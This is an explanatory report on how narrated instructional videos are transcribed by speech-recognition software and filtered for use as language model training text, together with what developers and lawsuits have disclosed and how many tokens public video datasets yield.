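# Automatic Speech Transcription of Instructional Video as a Source of Language Model Training Text

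## How narrated video becomes training text

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software converts recorded speech into text. Developers of large language models can run it on the sound tracks of videos and add the transcripts to a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a language model first learns to predict the next token. A token is the unit of text the model reads, about three quarters of an English word on average. Instructional videos, in which a speaker explains or demonstrates how to do something, are one source of these transcripts. They range from university lectures to bread-baking lessons, and many contain procedural content, meaning the steps needed to reach a result and the order in which to take them.

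Transcribing instructional video matters to AI safety because some developers filter text before training to try to remove knowledge useful for weapons. A filter that works on web pages may not work as well on transcripts, which have no headings, follow the loose grammar of speech, and can contain wrong words in place of technical terms. How many of these problems reach the filter depends on the steps that turn a recording into training text.

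### Download and speech detection

In a ten-minute video, a baker makes a white loaf and kneads in silence for two minutes. The first step in turning the video into training text is to download it, often with yt-dlp, an open-source program that fetches files from YouTube and similar sites. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) found 1.3 billion video links in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They tried to download 130 million of them using 2,000 virtual servers and obtained 80 million videos totaling 13.5 million hours, with a mean length of 10.1 minutes. They added no safety filter at this stage, reasoning that the platforms already moderate their content. They built the collection for training on pictures and sound, but a text pipeline could begin the same way.

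A more selective approach is to choose the channels by hand. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) did this for the Common Pile v0.1, a corpus of openly licensed text, transcribing 1.1 million videos from more than 2,000 speech-heavy YouTube channels.

Next, many pipelines run voice activity detection, in which a small model marks where somebody is speaking. In the bread lesson, this step drops the kneading and any music without speech. *WhisperX* (2023) describes one such system, and *OxfordVGG Submission to the EGO4D AV Transcription Challenge* (2023) lists its steps. The software finds the speech, cuts and merges it into chunks of about 30 seconds, transcribes the chunks in parallel, and aligns the words with the sound to give each word a time. The eight minutes of speech in the bread lesson would fill about sixteen chunks. In *WhisperX*, cutting at detected speech made transcription twelve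 times faster and reduced repetition and hallucination (words that nobody spoke).

### How Whisper works

Whisper is the recognizer inside WhisperX and the one Kandpal and colleagues used. OpenAI released it in 2022, and *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time. It takes overlapping 25-millisecond slices, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which, like human hearing, is finer at low pitches. Whisper then takes the logarithm of each measurement. The result is a log-Mel spectrogram, in effect a picture of the sound, with 80 rows and 3,000 columns for each half minute of the baker's talk.

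Two neural networks then process the picture, both of them Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The encoder turns it into a series of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, that represent each moment of sound in its context. The decoder produces the text one token at a time. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) gives the probability of a whole transcript as a product with one factor for each token. Written out, the formula is

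$$P(t_1, \dots, t_K \mid a) = P(t_1 \mid a) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1, a) \times \cdots \times P(t_K \mid t_1, \dots, t_{K-1}, a)$$

Here *a* is the audio recording, *K* is the number of tokens in the transcript, and $t_1$ to $t_K$ are the tokens in order. Each token's probability depends on the recording and the tokens before it. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an audio-conditional language model.

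Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that this supervision is "weak" because nobody guarantees that the transcripts are accurate. Many came from older recognizers, and the team did not want Whisper to learn to imitate their output. They removed transcripts with signs of machine transcription, such as text entirely in capitals or without a single comma. After training a first model, they inspected the sources with high error rates by hand and removed the poor ones. They left the style of the remaining transcripts largely unchanged, so Whisper learned to output punctuation and capitals along with the words.

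The same formula explains why Whisper's mistakes tend to be fluent. Suppose the baker drops a tin while saying how long the loaf should stay in the oven. The noise largely drowns out the number, but some number of minutes is still very probable after "bake it for", and the decoder may well supply one. The resulting sentence is grammatical and correctly spelled, but the number is invented. Early Whisper models made a similar mistake with names. Many web transcripts include the speaker's name, which a recording rarely reveals, so the models filled in plausible names that were almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues stopped this with a short round of extra training on transcripts without names. They report other faults that remained, including transcripts that get stuck in repeating loops, omit the first or last words of a segment, or have no relation to the sound. Larger models confused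 similar-sounding words less often, but these other faults were harder to reduce.

Whisper transcribes long recordings in 30-second windows and uses the times it has predicted to decide how far to move the window forward, so a mistake in one window can cause errors in the next. Radford and colleagues added several checks, one of which compresses the output with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so if the compression ratio exceeds 2.4, the software decodes the window again with more randomness. This check catches text repeated in a loop, but not a single error such as a wrong baking time.

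### Recognizers since Whisper

Whisper is no longer the most accurate or the fastest recognizer. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) maintain the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public comparison that covered 86 systems on 27 March 2026. On English recordings longer than 30 seconds, Whisper large-v3 transcribed speech at about 69 times real-time speed on one graphics processor. Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3, a smaller NVIDIA model, ran at 1,000 times real-time speed with a slightly lower error rate. At those speeds, transcribing all 13.5 million hours of LAION-BVD would take roughly 197,000 processor-hours with Whisper and 13,500 with Parakeet. The computing time needed is therefore a weak barrier for a large developer, and it has been falling.

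*Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes an even faster model, which led the same leaderboard on speed on 4 September 2026. The model has an encoder but no text-generating decoder, and it assigns a label to each short slice of sound directly. That should make it less likely to invent fluent text, although Kingsbury and colleagues measured word errors and did not count hallucinations separately.

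Pipelines have changed more slowly than the leaderboard. *Emilia2* (2026), a 229,000-hour collection of internet speech, uses Qwen3-ASR, a recognizer built on a language model, for 30 languages and a separate model for Indic ones. *Typhoon ASR Real-time* (2026) still labels its Thai audio by majority vote among three versions of Whisper. Both pipelines produce data for speech software, not text for language models, so they are only indirect evidence of what a language model developer would choose today. About a third of the open models on the leaderboard also reuse Whisper's encoder or its design.

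### Captions that need no recognizer

A developer can download a video's existing captions instead of running speech recognition. The platform generates some of these captions automatically. *Neural Speech Recognizer* (Soltau, Liao and Sak, 2016), a paper from Google, describes automatic captions as variable in quality and generally no better than human captions, but possible to produce at scale. Their quality depends on which recognizer the platform was using when it generated them, whereas a developer who runs Whisper chooses the version and settings.

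Other captions come from people, usually the uploader. Researchers often treat these captions as correct. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) selects YouTube videos that have manually created subtitles. But a person who writes captions may tidy the speech, shorten it or ignore it. Soltau and colleagues started with about 500,000 hours of video that had English captions from users and kept only the quarter where the caption matched the output of a 2016 recognizer. The rest was not necessarily wrong, since the recognizer also made many mistakes. Some uploaders, however, fill the caption field with text meant to attract search engines. Wojnar, Hryszko and Roman (2023) suggest in *Mi-Go* that comparing captions with Whisper's output could detect this misuse.

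### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recognizer's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). It counts the smallest number of changes that would turn the recognizer's output into the correct transcript:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of substituted words, *D* the number of deleted words, *I* the number of inserted words, and *N* the number of words the speaker said.

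Suppose the baker says "let the dough rise for forty minutes in the bowl" and the recognizer outputs "so let the doe rise for fourteen minutes in bowl". It has inserted "so", deleted the second "the", and substituted "doe" for "dough" and "fourteen" for "forty". Four errors in ten words give a word error rate (WER) of 40 percent, far worse than a modern recognizer would normally do on clear speech. WER counts the four errors equally and doesn't show which words are wrong. The missing "the" doesn't affect the recipe, but a cook who trusts "fourteen" will bake the loaf 26 minutes too early.

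The word error rate (WER) can exceed 1 because nothing limits the number of insertions. Wojnar and colleagues tested Whisper's large model on 124 YouTube videos and found a median of 0.081 but a maximum of 3.987, almost four errors for every word of the uploaded caption. A caption that does not follow the speech will produce a figure like that even if the recognizer works perfectly. Testers also normalize both texts before comparing them. On the leaderboard, Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capitals and filler words such as "um", and they standardize spellings and numbers. This makes the comparison fair to the recognizers, but a corpus filter receives the text without normalization. Two recognizers with the same WER can therefore differ in whether their output is punctuated and free of fillers or an unbroken run of words.

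### Joining and filtering

The developer now removes the time markers and joins the sixteen chunks of the bread lesson into one document, which contains only what the baker said. Where the baker holds up a spoon and says "about this much", the transcript includes those words but not the amount they refer to. It also lacks the ingredient list and numbered steps that a recipe page would have, unless the baker reads them aloud.

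Developers then filter the text, and three kinds of filter are relevant here. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that removes text it scores as badly written, repetitive or useless for training. A toxicity filter is a classifier that removes abusive, hateful or obscene text. A hazard filter removes information useful for weapons or other serious harm. It may use a classifier or a blocklist, which is a list of terms that lead the developer to remove or further examine any document containing them. Not every pipeline has all three filters. For example, the main account of the Common Pile's preprocessing includes toxicity classifiers but mentions no hazard filter.

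A document can pass one of these filters and fail another. As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants to keep language models from learning to make sourdough and sets its hazard filter to remove instructions for it. A rambling lesson on white bread may fail the quality filter but pass the other two. If the lesson is well spoken but the baker swears, the toxicity filter would probably remove it. A polite, well-organized sourdough lesson would pass the quality and toxicity filters, so only the hazard filter could keep it out of the corpus. It is therefore hard to tell what a developer removed when it "filtered" its transcripts without knowing which kind of filter it used.

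Recall and precision measure how well such a filter performs. Recall is the share of target documents that it catches, and precision is the share of caught documents that are targets. If 50 of 1,000 transcripts teach sourdough, and the filter removes 60 transcripts, 40 of them sourdough lessons, its recall is 40/50, or 80 percent, and its precision is 40/60, or about 67 percent. Ten sourdough lessons enter training, and the corpus loses 20 harmless documents. A stricter filter might remove 200 transcripts and catch 48 of the 50 lessons. Recall would rise to 96 percent, but precision would fall to 24 percent, and the corpus would lose 152 harmless documents. The loss a developer will accept depends on how bad it would be to miss a target and how much text there is to spare.

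Speech recognition errors can lower a filter's recall. If the recognizer outputs "sour dough" as two words, a blocklist with only the one-word spelling finds no match. A classifier that uses the whole transcript is more likely to catch it, because the transcript still mentions the flour, the starter and the long rise. Experiments would be needed to show how far this holds for real recognizers and classifiers.

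### Duplicates and tokens

People upload the same video more than once, and repeated text harms training, so developers also remove duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90 percent of their 20-grams, which are runs of 20 consecutive words. Differences in speech recognition can make this test miss duplicate transcripts, a problem that doesn't arise with copied web pages. If a second upload of the bread lesson has poorer sound, for example, the recognizer may transcribe it slightly differently. A transcript of 1,200 words contains 1,181 20-grams, and one changed word in the middle of the text breaks 20 of them. Six scattered differences break 120, just over 10 percent, so both copies stay in the corpus. An exact copy of the sound track, run through the same software with the same settings, should normally produce the same text, which the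 test would catch.

The last step is tokenization. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (64,000 entries for the models trained on the Common Pile). Common words such as "flour" usually become one token, while a rare word or a misrecognized name splits into several.

At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech contains 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens at three quarters of a word per token. A million hours would make about 12 billion tokens. The speaking rate is a round number, and the rates in Soltau and colleagues' YouTube data are slightly higher. Their test set had about 250,000 words in roughly 25 hours, or 167 words a minute, and their training set had 1.2 billion words in 125,000 hours, or 160 a minute. So 12,000 tokens an hour is probably a little low for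 video full of talk, but it can be too high for demonstrations, because datasets usually report hours of video rather than hours of speech. The ten-minute bread lesson, with its two silent minutes, comes to about 1,600 tokens rather than 2,000.

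## What developers have disclosed about transcribing and filtering video speech

The companies behind the most widely used language models do not publish their training data. Public information about transcripts in that data comes from company statements, court records, and press reports, and the most specific claim comes from the press reports, which rely on unnamed sources.

### The million-hour report

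In April 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than one million hours of YouTube video and trained GPT-4 on the text (Metz et al., 2024, *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI*). According to the article, OpenAI had run out of reputable English text by late 2021. Employees discussed transcribing podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos, and the company built Whisper to do it. Some employees worried about YouTube's rules, which forbid automated access and any use of videos for applications "independent" of the platform, but they believed that training on the videos was fair use.

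Eight people described the shortage of text to the Times, six said why OpenAI made Whisper, and three with knowledge of the internal discussions gave the million-hour figure. Two of those three said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped collect the videos. The Times names none of these people. It had recordings of internal meetings for its account of Meta, but it cites no recording or document for OpenAI's transcripts.

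The figure of a million hours is technically plausible, though this doesn't show that OpenAI did the work. Transcribing that much audio at Whisper large-v3's leaderboard speed would take about 14,500 processor-hours, and a company training GPT-4 could have used ten times that on slower equipment. The million hours are separate from the audio OpenAI used to train Whisper.

Many later accounts repeat the figure without adding evidence, so they usually rest on the word of the same three people. The NZ Herald printed a shortened copy of the Times article, and Olson (2024) credits the number to the Times in *Big Tech's trapped in a glass house on AI data snatching*.

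OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the report. The company told the Times that it uses "numerous sources" of data and curates a unique dataset for each model. Olson recounts that a few weeks earlier, an interviewer had asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether the company had trained its systems on YouTube videos. She answered, "Actually, I'm not sure about that." Both statements come from OpenAI itself, but they are too vague to support or contradict the report.

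Even if the figure is right, it is unclear whether a million hours went into training or only into the pool from which OpenAI selected. Deduplication and quality filtering could have removed a large part. Metz and colleagues describe the transcripts as "conversational text" and do not estimate how many came from lectures or how-to videos. They also do not report which filters OpenAI applied. They mention that researchers often removed hate speech from public web datasets, but they are describing toxicity filtering in the field in general.

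### Google and its own platform

Google owns YouTube, so it does not need to scrape the site. Five people told the Times that Google had also transcribed YouTube videos to get text for its AI models. Two people said some Google employees knew OpenAI was doing the same and did not object, partly because a complaint might have drawn attention to Google's own transcription.

Google said on the record that its models "are trained on some YouTube content", as its agreements with creators allow. This is stronger evidence than anything OpenAI has said, but "content" could mean pictures, sound, captions, titles or comments. Google spokesman Matt Bryant said that the company had no knowledge of OpenAI's practices and prohibited unauthorized scraping. That could be true of the company's official position even if some employees knew more. Meta similarly said that it had billions of publicly shared images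 and videos from Instagram and Facebook for training, but did not mention speech.

Google has published much more about its speech recognizers. In 2021, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2021), in *BigSSL*, described three collections of YouTube audio:

| Collection | Hours | Text that goes with the sound |
|---|---|---|
| YT-L | 350,000, plus 1,000 of labeled audio | User-uploaded transcripts, kept where they appeared to match the speech |
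| YT-T | 500,000 | Transcripts generated by an older Google recognizer |
| YT-U | 900,000 | None |

To build YT-U, the team randomly collected 3 million hours of audio from "speech-heavy" videos, including lectures, news and interviews. The team used the older recognizer to find the speech and cut everything else, which left roughly a million hours. The new model, which had up to 8 billion parameters, first learned from this audio without any text. The team hid parts of each recording and trained the model to pick out the representation that belonged in each gap. The model then learned to transcribe from YT-T. The videos in YT-T had transcripts from their uploaders, but the team replaced these with transcripts from the older recognizer. In some experiments, the team also dropped the half of the utterances with the recognizer's lowest confidence scores.

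*BigSSL* shows that by 2021 Google could run a speech recognizer over half a million hours of YouTube and store the output as text. Zhang and colleagues used the audio and the transcripts to train speech recognizers and audio classifiers. Adding the transcripts to a pretraining corpus would have been a small further step. The paper does not show that Google trains language models on YouTube speech, although people sometimes use it to argue this. The only direct testimony on whether Google took that step comes from the Times's five unnamed sources.

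The filtering described in the paper kept only about a third of the audio, even though the videos were chosen for being full of speech. If the Times's sources meant hours of video, OpenAI's million hours may therefore have produced far less text than a million hours of speech would.

### What the lawsuits have established

Lawsuits are the most likely way to get a firm answer, because a court case can force a company to hand over internal records. In August 2024 a video creator, David Millette, filed proposed class actions against OpenAI and Google. MLex's *Litigation over YouTube user claims around transcribing videos to train AI* quotes his central allegation, "the surreptitious, non-consensual transcription of millions of YouTube users' videos".

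OpenAI's first response to the complaint, in September 2024, was to call it a "carbon copy" of claims that courts had already thrown out, according to Law360's *Millette v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. This legal argument can succeed whether or not the transcription happened, so it is not a denial.

The court has not decided the factual question either. In March 2025, Judge Edward Davila's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the state-law claims after the plaintiffs chose not to defend them, and let the direct copyright infringement claim continue. The one-paragraph order makes no finding about transcripts. Law360 reported that month that the creators had agreed to drop a similar case against Nvidia. By December 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) marked the Google case as voluntarily dismissed as well.

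That left the case against OpenAI, which soon stalled. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* records that OpenAI had asked for a single court to handle twelve copyright actions, including Millette's. The panel sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In May 2025, lawyers told his court in the *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (2025) that Millette's suit concerned a separate group of works and that his counsel had agreed to stay, or pause, the case. The suit was still listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) in late August 2026.

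The rest of the combined litigation has gone much further. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein to rule without a trial on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). That dispute centers on books and news articles, but a ruling could settle whether developers may train on transcripts, even if no one has established that OpenAI did.

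Filings in the same litigation that became public on 17 September 2026 quote Brockman, the executive whom the Times's sources named as a collector of videos. But the passages in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence* concern how well language models handle news text and a way around the Times's paywall. If OpenAI holds comparable internal messages about YouTube, they would most likely surface in Millette's case, which is paused.

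More recent suits concern video files. In early April 2026 the owners of three YouTube channels sued OpenAI over Sora, its video-generating model. They have filed similar suits against Apple, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and Snap, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sued by Three YouTube Channels* (2026). They rely on a section of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. They argue in Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2026) that YouTube lets anyone watch a video in its player but protects the underlying file with measures such as a "rolling cipher", a calculation a browser must perform before the site will deliver the data. They allege that OpenAI used yt-dlp or similar software to get around these measures.

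OpenAI has said that it trained Sora on industry-standard datasets and web crawls, without naming them. The plaintiffs infer from common practice in the field that these included four well-known video datasets, one of which is HowTo100M, an index of narrated how-to videos. They point out that such datasets contain links and timestamps rather than the videos themselves, so a developer who wants to use one has to get the files from YouTube. The alleged use is training a video model, which does not imply that anyone transcribed the narration for GPT-4 or a later language model.

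According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI argues that YouTube's locks may not have existed when it retrieved the videos, and that it never encountered a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from programs) on the plaintiffs' works. Both arguments seem to assume that OpenAI downloaded something, but they are not necessarily an admission. The wording comes from its opponents, and a motion to dismiss asks whether a complaint would justify a lawsuit if its allegations were true, so defendants routinely argue as if they were.

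The creators' early victories prove little about the facts, because judges at this stage must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations. In August 2026, a California court allowed nearly identical claims against Snap to proceed, and MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reported in October that the claim against Apple could proceed too. The hearing on OpenAI's motion is set for 17 December 2026. Even a final judgment against OpenAI might not mention transcripts, because the claim concerns how a developer obtained a file, not what it did with the soundtrack afterward.

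As of November 2026, the record contains a direct allegation of transcription, which no court has tested. It contains no ruling or reported admission that confirms the million-hour figure, and no denial.

### What developers say about hazard filters

The GPT-4 technical report, released with the model in March 2023, gives little information about what OpenAI removed from any YouTube transcripts it used for training. OpenAI declined to describe how it constructed the dataset. It disclosed one content filter, which used classifiers and a word list to reduce the amount of inappropriate erotic text. It did not describe a pretraining filter for content about chemical or biological weapons, but it may have used one without disclosing it, since it withheld nearly all details about the dataset.

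OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-4o. In the model's August 2024 system card, which describes its risks and safeguards, the company said it used classifiers to filter out training data that could contribute to information hazards, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The card also lists images, audio and video among the training data, but does not specify whether the classifiers examined only web pages or also captions, transcripts and the words spoken in recordings.

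OpenAI reused those filters for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Their model card describes the training data as text-only, a description that would still fit a corpus with many transcribed video lectures.

Other developers have been less specific. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) mentions cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification, but does not list the categories the classifiers looked for. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists speech and video among the pretraining data and refers to safety filtering in general terms. Neither description is detailed enough to show whether the developer screened all of its video transcripts for hazardous content, or any of them.

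Even a detailed report can leave it unclear whether a model was trained on transcribed speech. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) devotes well over 100 pages to Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, which it calls diverse, curated and high-quality. The report has separate parts on web pages, on code, and on scientific text and PDF files, but none on audio or video. This makes a large in-house transcription effort less likely, since developers who went to that trouble would probably describe it. The corpus could still include transcripts from the web crawl, for example from a university page that prints the text of a lecture below the recording.

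The Beam report also includes a long safety chapter with evaluations on biological and chemical weapons, and the developers state that the model refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests. That figure measures the finished model's behavior and does not show how well the developers filtered its pretraining data. A model can refuse to repeat a dangerous procedure it learned from a transcript, whereas good filtering may prevent it from learning the procedure at all. The difference matters particularly for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

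Developers' general statements about filtering can reasonably be read as covering transcripts. Developers usually convert all their text to a common format before the later stages of filtering, and a classifier run on the combined corpus would screen transcripts too unless the developer excluded them. But developers often process each source separately, with filters chosen to suit it, and someone who trusts the video platform's own moderation, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did, may see no need for a hazard filter on transcripts. Unless a developer says whether its filters covered transcripts, either reading is a guess.

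### Models that learn from sound directly

Some newer models take in audio without converting it to words first, as OpenAI and Google say of GPT-4o and Gemini. The developer turns the sound into a series of vectors or audio tokens, and the model learns from those. This could make transcripts less important as training text, but it makes filtering harder because blocklists and text classifiers don't work on audio tokens. The developer still has to transcribe the recording to filter it, or judge the video by its title and description.

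Such models probably also receive transcripts as text. In *BigSSL*, Zhang and colleagues trained the part of the model that represents sound on 900,000 hours of audio without any text, but they needed recordings paired with transcripts to make it write down what people said. A language model that answers spoken questions needs some similar link between sound and text, and paired transcripts are the obvious way to supply it. The developers' public documents do not give the proportion of speech that their models receive as sound, as text or as both. If a developer filters the two forms separately, a lesson's transcript could fail the hazard filter while its sound track stays in the training data, and the model could still learn the hazardous procedure from the sound.

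### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, a kind of disclosure that American developers have mostly avoided. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the summary. Providers use it to report which types of data they trained on, including audio and video, and roughly how much of each. They also list the main public datasets they used and the internet domains from which they scraped the most content.

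A completed summary could corroborate part of the million-hour story. A provider that listed youtube.com among its top domains would be stating that it had scraped the site at scale, but the listing would not show what it kept. If a developer downloaded the bread lesson, transcribed it and deleted the recording, the model would never receive any sound. The developer could reasonably report the lesson as text and leave it out of the amount given for audio. Two summaries could therefore look alike even if one corpus contained a billion tokens of transcripts and the other contained none, unless a provider chose to disclose the transcripts.

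On filtering, the template covers what the provider did to remove illegal content from the training data. Illegal content overlaps only partly with hazardous knowledge. A lecture on a dangerous organism may be legal to publish and still contain material that a hazard filter should catch. A provider can therefore answer fully without disclosing whether it used a hazard filter or applied one to the transcripts.

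## How much transcribed instruction public datasets contain

Researchers who release datasets usually publish the counts that companies withhold. Six public collections give a fair idea of how much text the speech in online video yields. Researchers built three to train models that learn from pictures and speech together, and the other three to train language models. A language model developer could reuse the speech from the first three, but their existence doesn't show that anyone has.

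### Six collections

The smallest of the six covers only cooking. For *VideoBERT*, Sun, Myers and colleagues (2019) gathered 312,000 cooking videos from YouTube, none longer than 15 minutes, totaling 23,186 hours. They wanted a model to connect what a cook says with what the camera shows, so they requested YouTube's automatic captions. YouTube supplied captions for 180,000 of the videos, 120,000 of them in English, so more than 60 percent of the set had no English text.

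Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019), in *HowTo100M*, took 23,611 physical tasks, such as pruning a tree, from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They searched YouTube for "how to" plus the name of each task and looked at the top 200 results. They removed videos that had fewer than 100 views, had fewer than 100 words of captions or ran longer than 2,000 seconds, which left 1.22 million. Uploaders wrote some of the captions, YouTube's recognizer produced others, and YouTube translated some automatically from other languages.

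Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *MERLOT*, built the broader YT-Temporal-180M dataset from the HowTo100M list, vlogs (personal video diaries) and the output of about 50,000 YouTube channels. They started with 27 million candidates and kept six million after dropping, among others, gaming videos, videos longer than 20 minutes and videos without English automatic captions.

The oldest of the three collections for language models is the set of YouTube captions in the Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), an 825 GiB text corpus assembled from 22 sources. The captions record the videos' speech, often in several languages for the same video, but were written by people, not generated by a speech recognizer.

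YouTube-Commons, released by the French company Pleias, contains transcripts of videos whose uploaders chose a license that allows reuse. It is part of Common Corpus, a text collection for training language models, according to the AI Alliance. Pleias' *Releasing Youtube-Commons* gave the dataset's initial size as 2 million videos and nearly 30 billion words. Oumi (2025) lists 3.16 million videos and nearly 45 billion words in the description included with its training software, probably because Pleias had since enlarged the dataset.

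Kandpal and colleagues left YouTube-Commons out of the Common Pile because they could not be confident that the right people had granted the licenses. Instead, they transcribed videos from channels they had picked by hand.

| Collection | Videos | Hours | Amount of text | How the text was made | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoBERT cooking set | 312,000 | 23,186 | English captions for 120,000 videos | YouTube's recognizer | Video models |
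| HowTo100M | 1.22 million | 134,472 | 136.6 million caption lines | Uploaders, YouTube's recognizer and machine translation | Video models |
| YT-Temporal-180M | 6 million | – | 180 million segments of up to 32 tokens | YouTube's recognizer, then a language model that tidied the text | Video models |
| The Pile, YouTube part | About 173,000 documents | – | 3.73 GiB (4.0 GB) | People | Language models |
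| YouTube-Commons | 3.16 million | – | Nearly 45 billion words | Transcripts plus machine translations of them | Language models |
| Common Pile, YouTube part | 1.13 million (998,104 after filtering) | Over 470,000 | 21.5 GB (18.6 GB after filtering) | Whisper | Language models |

The number of documents in the Pile's YouTube part comes from dividing its size by the average document length of 22.55 KiB.

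### From hours to tokens

These collections measure their text in different units, so comparing them requires some conversion. HowTo100M is the most useful starting point, because Huang, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Pretraining for Dense Video Captioning*, measured how much people actually say in it. They started a new segment wherever the speaker paused for more than two seconds or the segment reached 320 words. The result was 7.99 million segments, with an average of 78 words in 28.7 seconds:

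$$7.99 \text{ million} \times 78 \approx 623 \text{ million words} \approx 830 \text{ million tokens}$$

The speakers talk at about 163 words a minute, slightly faster than the round figure of 150. But the segments add up to only about 63,700 hours, less than half of HowTo100M's running time. Some of the missing time is silence, like the two minutes of kneading in the bread lesson, and some may come from videos lost before or during Huang and colleagues' preprocessing. An hour of how-to video in this collection yielded about 4,600 words, or 6,200 tokens, roughly half of the 12,000 tokens in an hour of continuous speech.

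The YouTube part of the Common Pile is much closer to the figure for continuous speech, as one would expect from channels chosen for their spoken content. At 12,000 tokens an hour, its 470,000 hours would make 5.6 billion tokens. The unfiltered transcripts are 21.5 GB, or 5.4 billion tokens at four bytes per token. The estimates from hours and from file size differ by less than 5 percent.

Kandpal and colleagues estimate that the filtered text contains 4.7 billion tokens. For each of their 30 sources, the token count in billions is the size in gigabytes divided by four. Gao and colleagues measured 0.293 tokens per byte across the whole Pile with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and that ratio would give 5.5 billion. The lower figure is probably more accurate for speech, because the Pile contains a lot of program code and mathematical markup, which usually split into more tokens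 per byte than plain English does.

The word count for YouTube-Commons needs the largest correction. The dataset's 3.16 million videos have 22.7 million transcripts, about 7.2 each, because Pleias added machine translations into several European languages. If a translation is about as long as its original, the 45 billion words contain only about 6.3 billion words of original speech, or 8.3 billion tokens. English was the original language for 71 percent of the content, or roughly 5.9 billion tokens. The translations are still training text, so training on the whole collection would include the same baking lesson in English, French, German and other languages.

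The next table compares these estimates with the 36 trillion tokens of text that Kandpal and colleagues give for Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The VideoBERT estimate assumes that the English videos are of average length and yield 6,200 tokens an hour.

| Collection | Estimated tokens | Share of 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| VideoBERT cooking set | 55 million | 0.0002% |
| HowTo100M | 830 million | 0.002% |
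| The Pile, YouTube part | 1.2 billion | 0.003% |
| Common Pile, YouTube part | 4.7 billion | 0.013% |
| YT-Temporal-180M | At most 5.8 billion | 0.016% |
| YouTube-Commons, original speech | 8.3 billion | 0.023% |
| YouTube-Commons with translations | 60 billion | 0.17% |
| One million hours of video | 6.2 to 12 billion | 0.017% to 0.033% |

The rows cannot be added together because YT-Temporal-180M includes most of HowTo100M, and the two collections of openly licensed videos may also overlap. The shares would be about one and a half times as large, but still tiny, if measured against the 23.8 trillion tokens on which Reflection trained Beam. Even if every minute of LAION-BVD's 13.5 million hours contained speech, the transcripts would total only about 160 billion tokens, under half a percent of 36 trillion.

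Developers also decide how many times to use each source in training, so a source's share of the training text can differ from its share of the collected text. The YouTube transcripts are 1.0 percent of the Common Pile's filtered text by size but only 0.47 percent of the text Kandpal and colleagues trained on. They used the transcripts once and repeated many other sources six times. They left the transcripts out of the last stage of training, which used a short list of sources they considered high in quality. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, included the Pile's YouTube captions twice, which raised their share from 0.45 to 0.60 percent.

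### How much of it teaches a task

Most of these tokens don't come from how-to videos. Two research teams each checked 100 randomly chosen videos by hand. In HowTo100M, Miech and colleagues found 71 instructional videos, 12 vlogs and 7 product reviews or advertisements, even though every search for the dataset had begun with "how to". In YT-Temporal-180M, Zellers and colleagues found only 16 videos that tried to teach the viewer a task. News studios made 29 of the 100, popular YouTubers 26 and media companies 24.

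Because each sample has only 100 videos, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 61 to 79 percent for HowTo100M and from 10 to 24 percent for YT-Temporal-180M. But the gap between the two results is far too large to be due to chance. It reflects what each team was looking for, and neither result estimates the instructional share of YouTube as a whole.

HowTo100M may account for most of the instruction in YT-Temporal-180M. Its videos make up about a fifth of the larger collection, and 71 percent of a fifth is 14 percent, close to the 16 percent that Zellers and colleagues found. Given the size of the sample, the share of how-to videos in the other four fifths could be anywhere from almost zero to about one in eight.

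Zellers and colleagues counted a video as instructional only if it tried to teach a task, which would presumably exclude a lecture on the biology of yeast. This definition suits a count of procedural content, since such a lecture may contain no instructions, but it means the 16 percent leaves out much of the teaching on YouTube.

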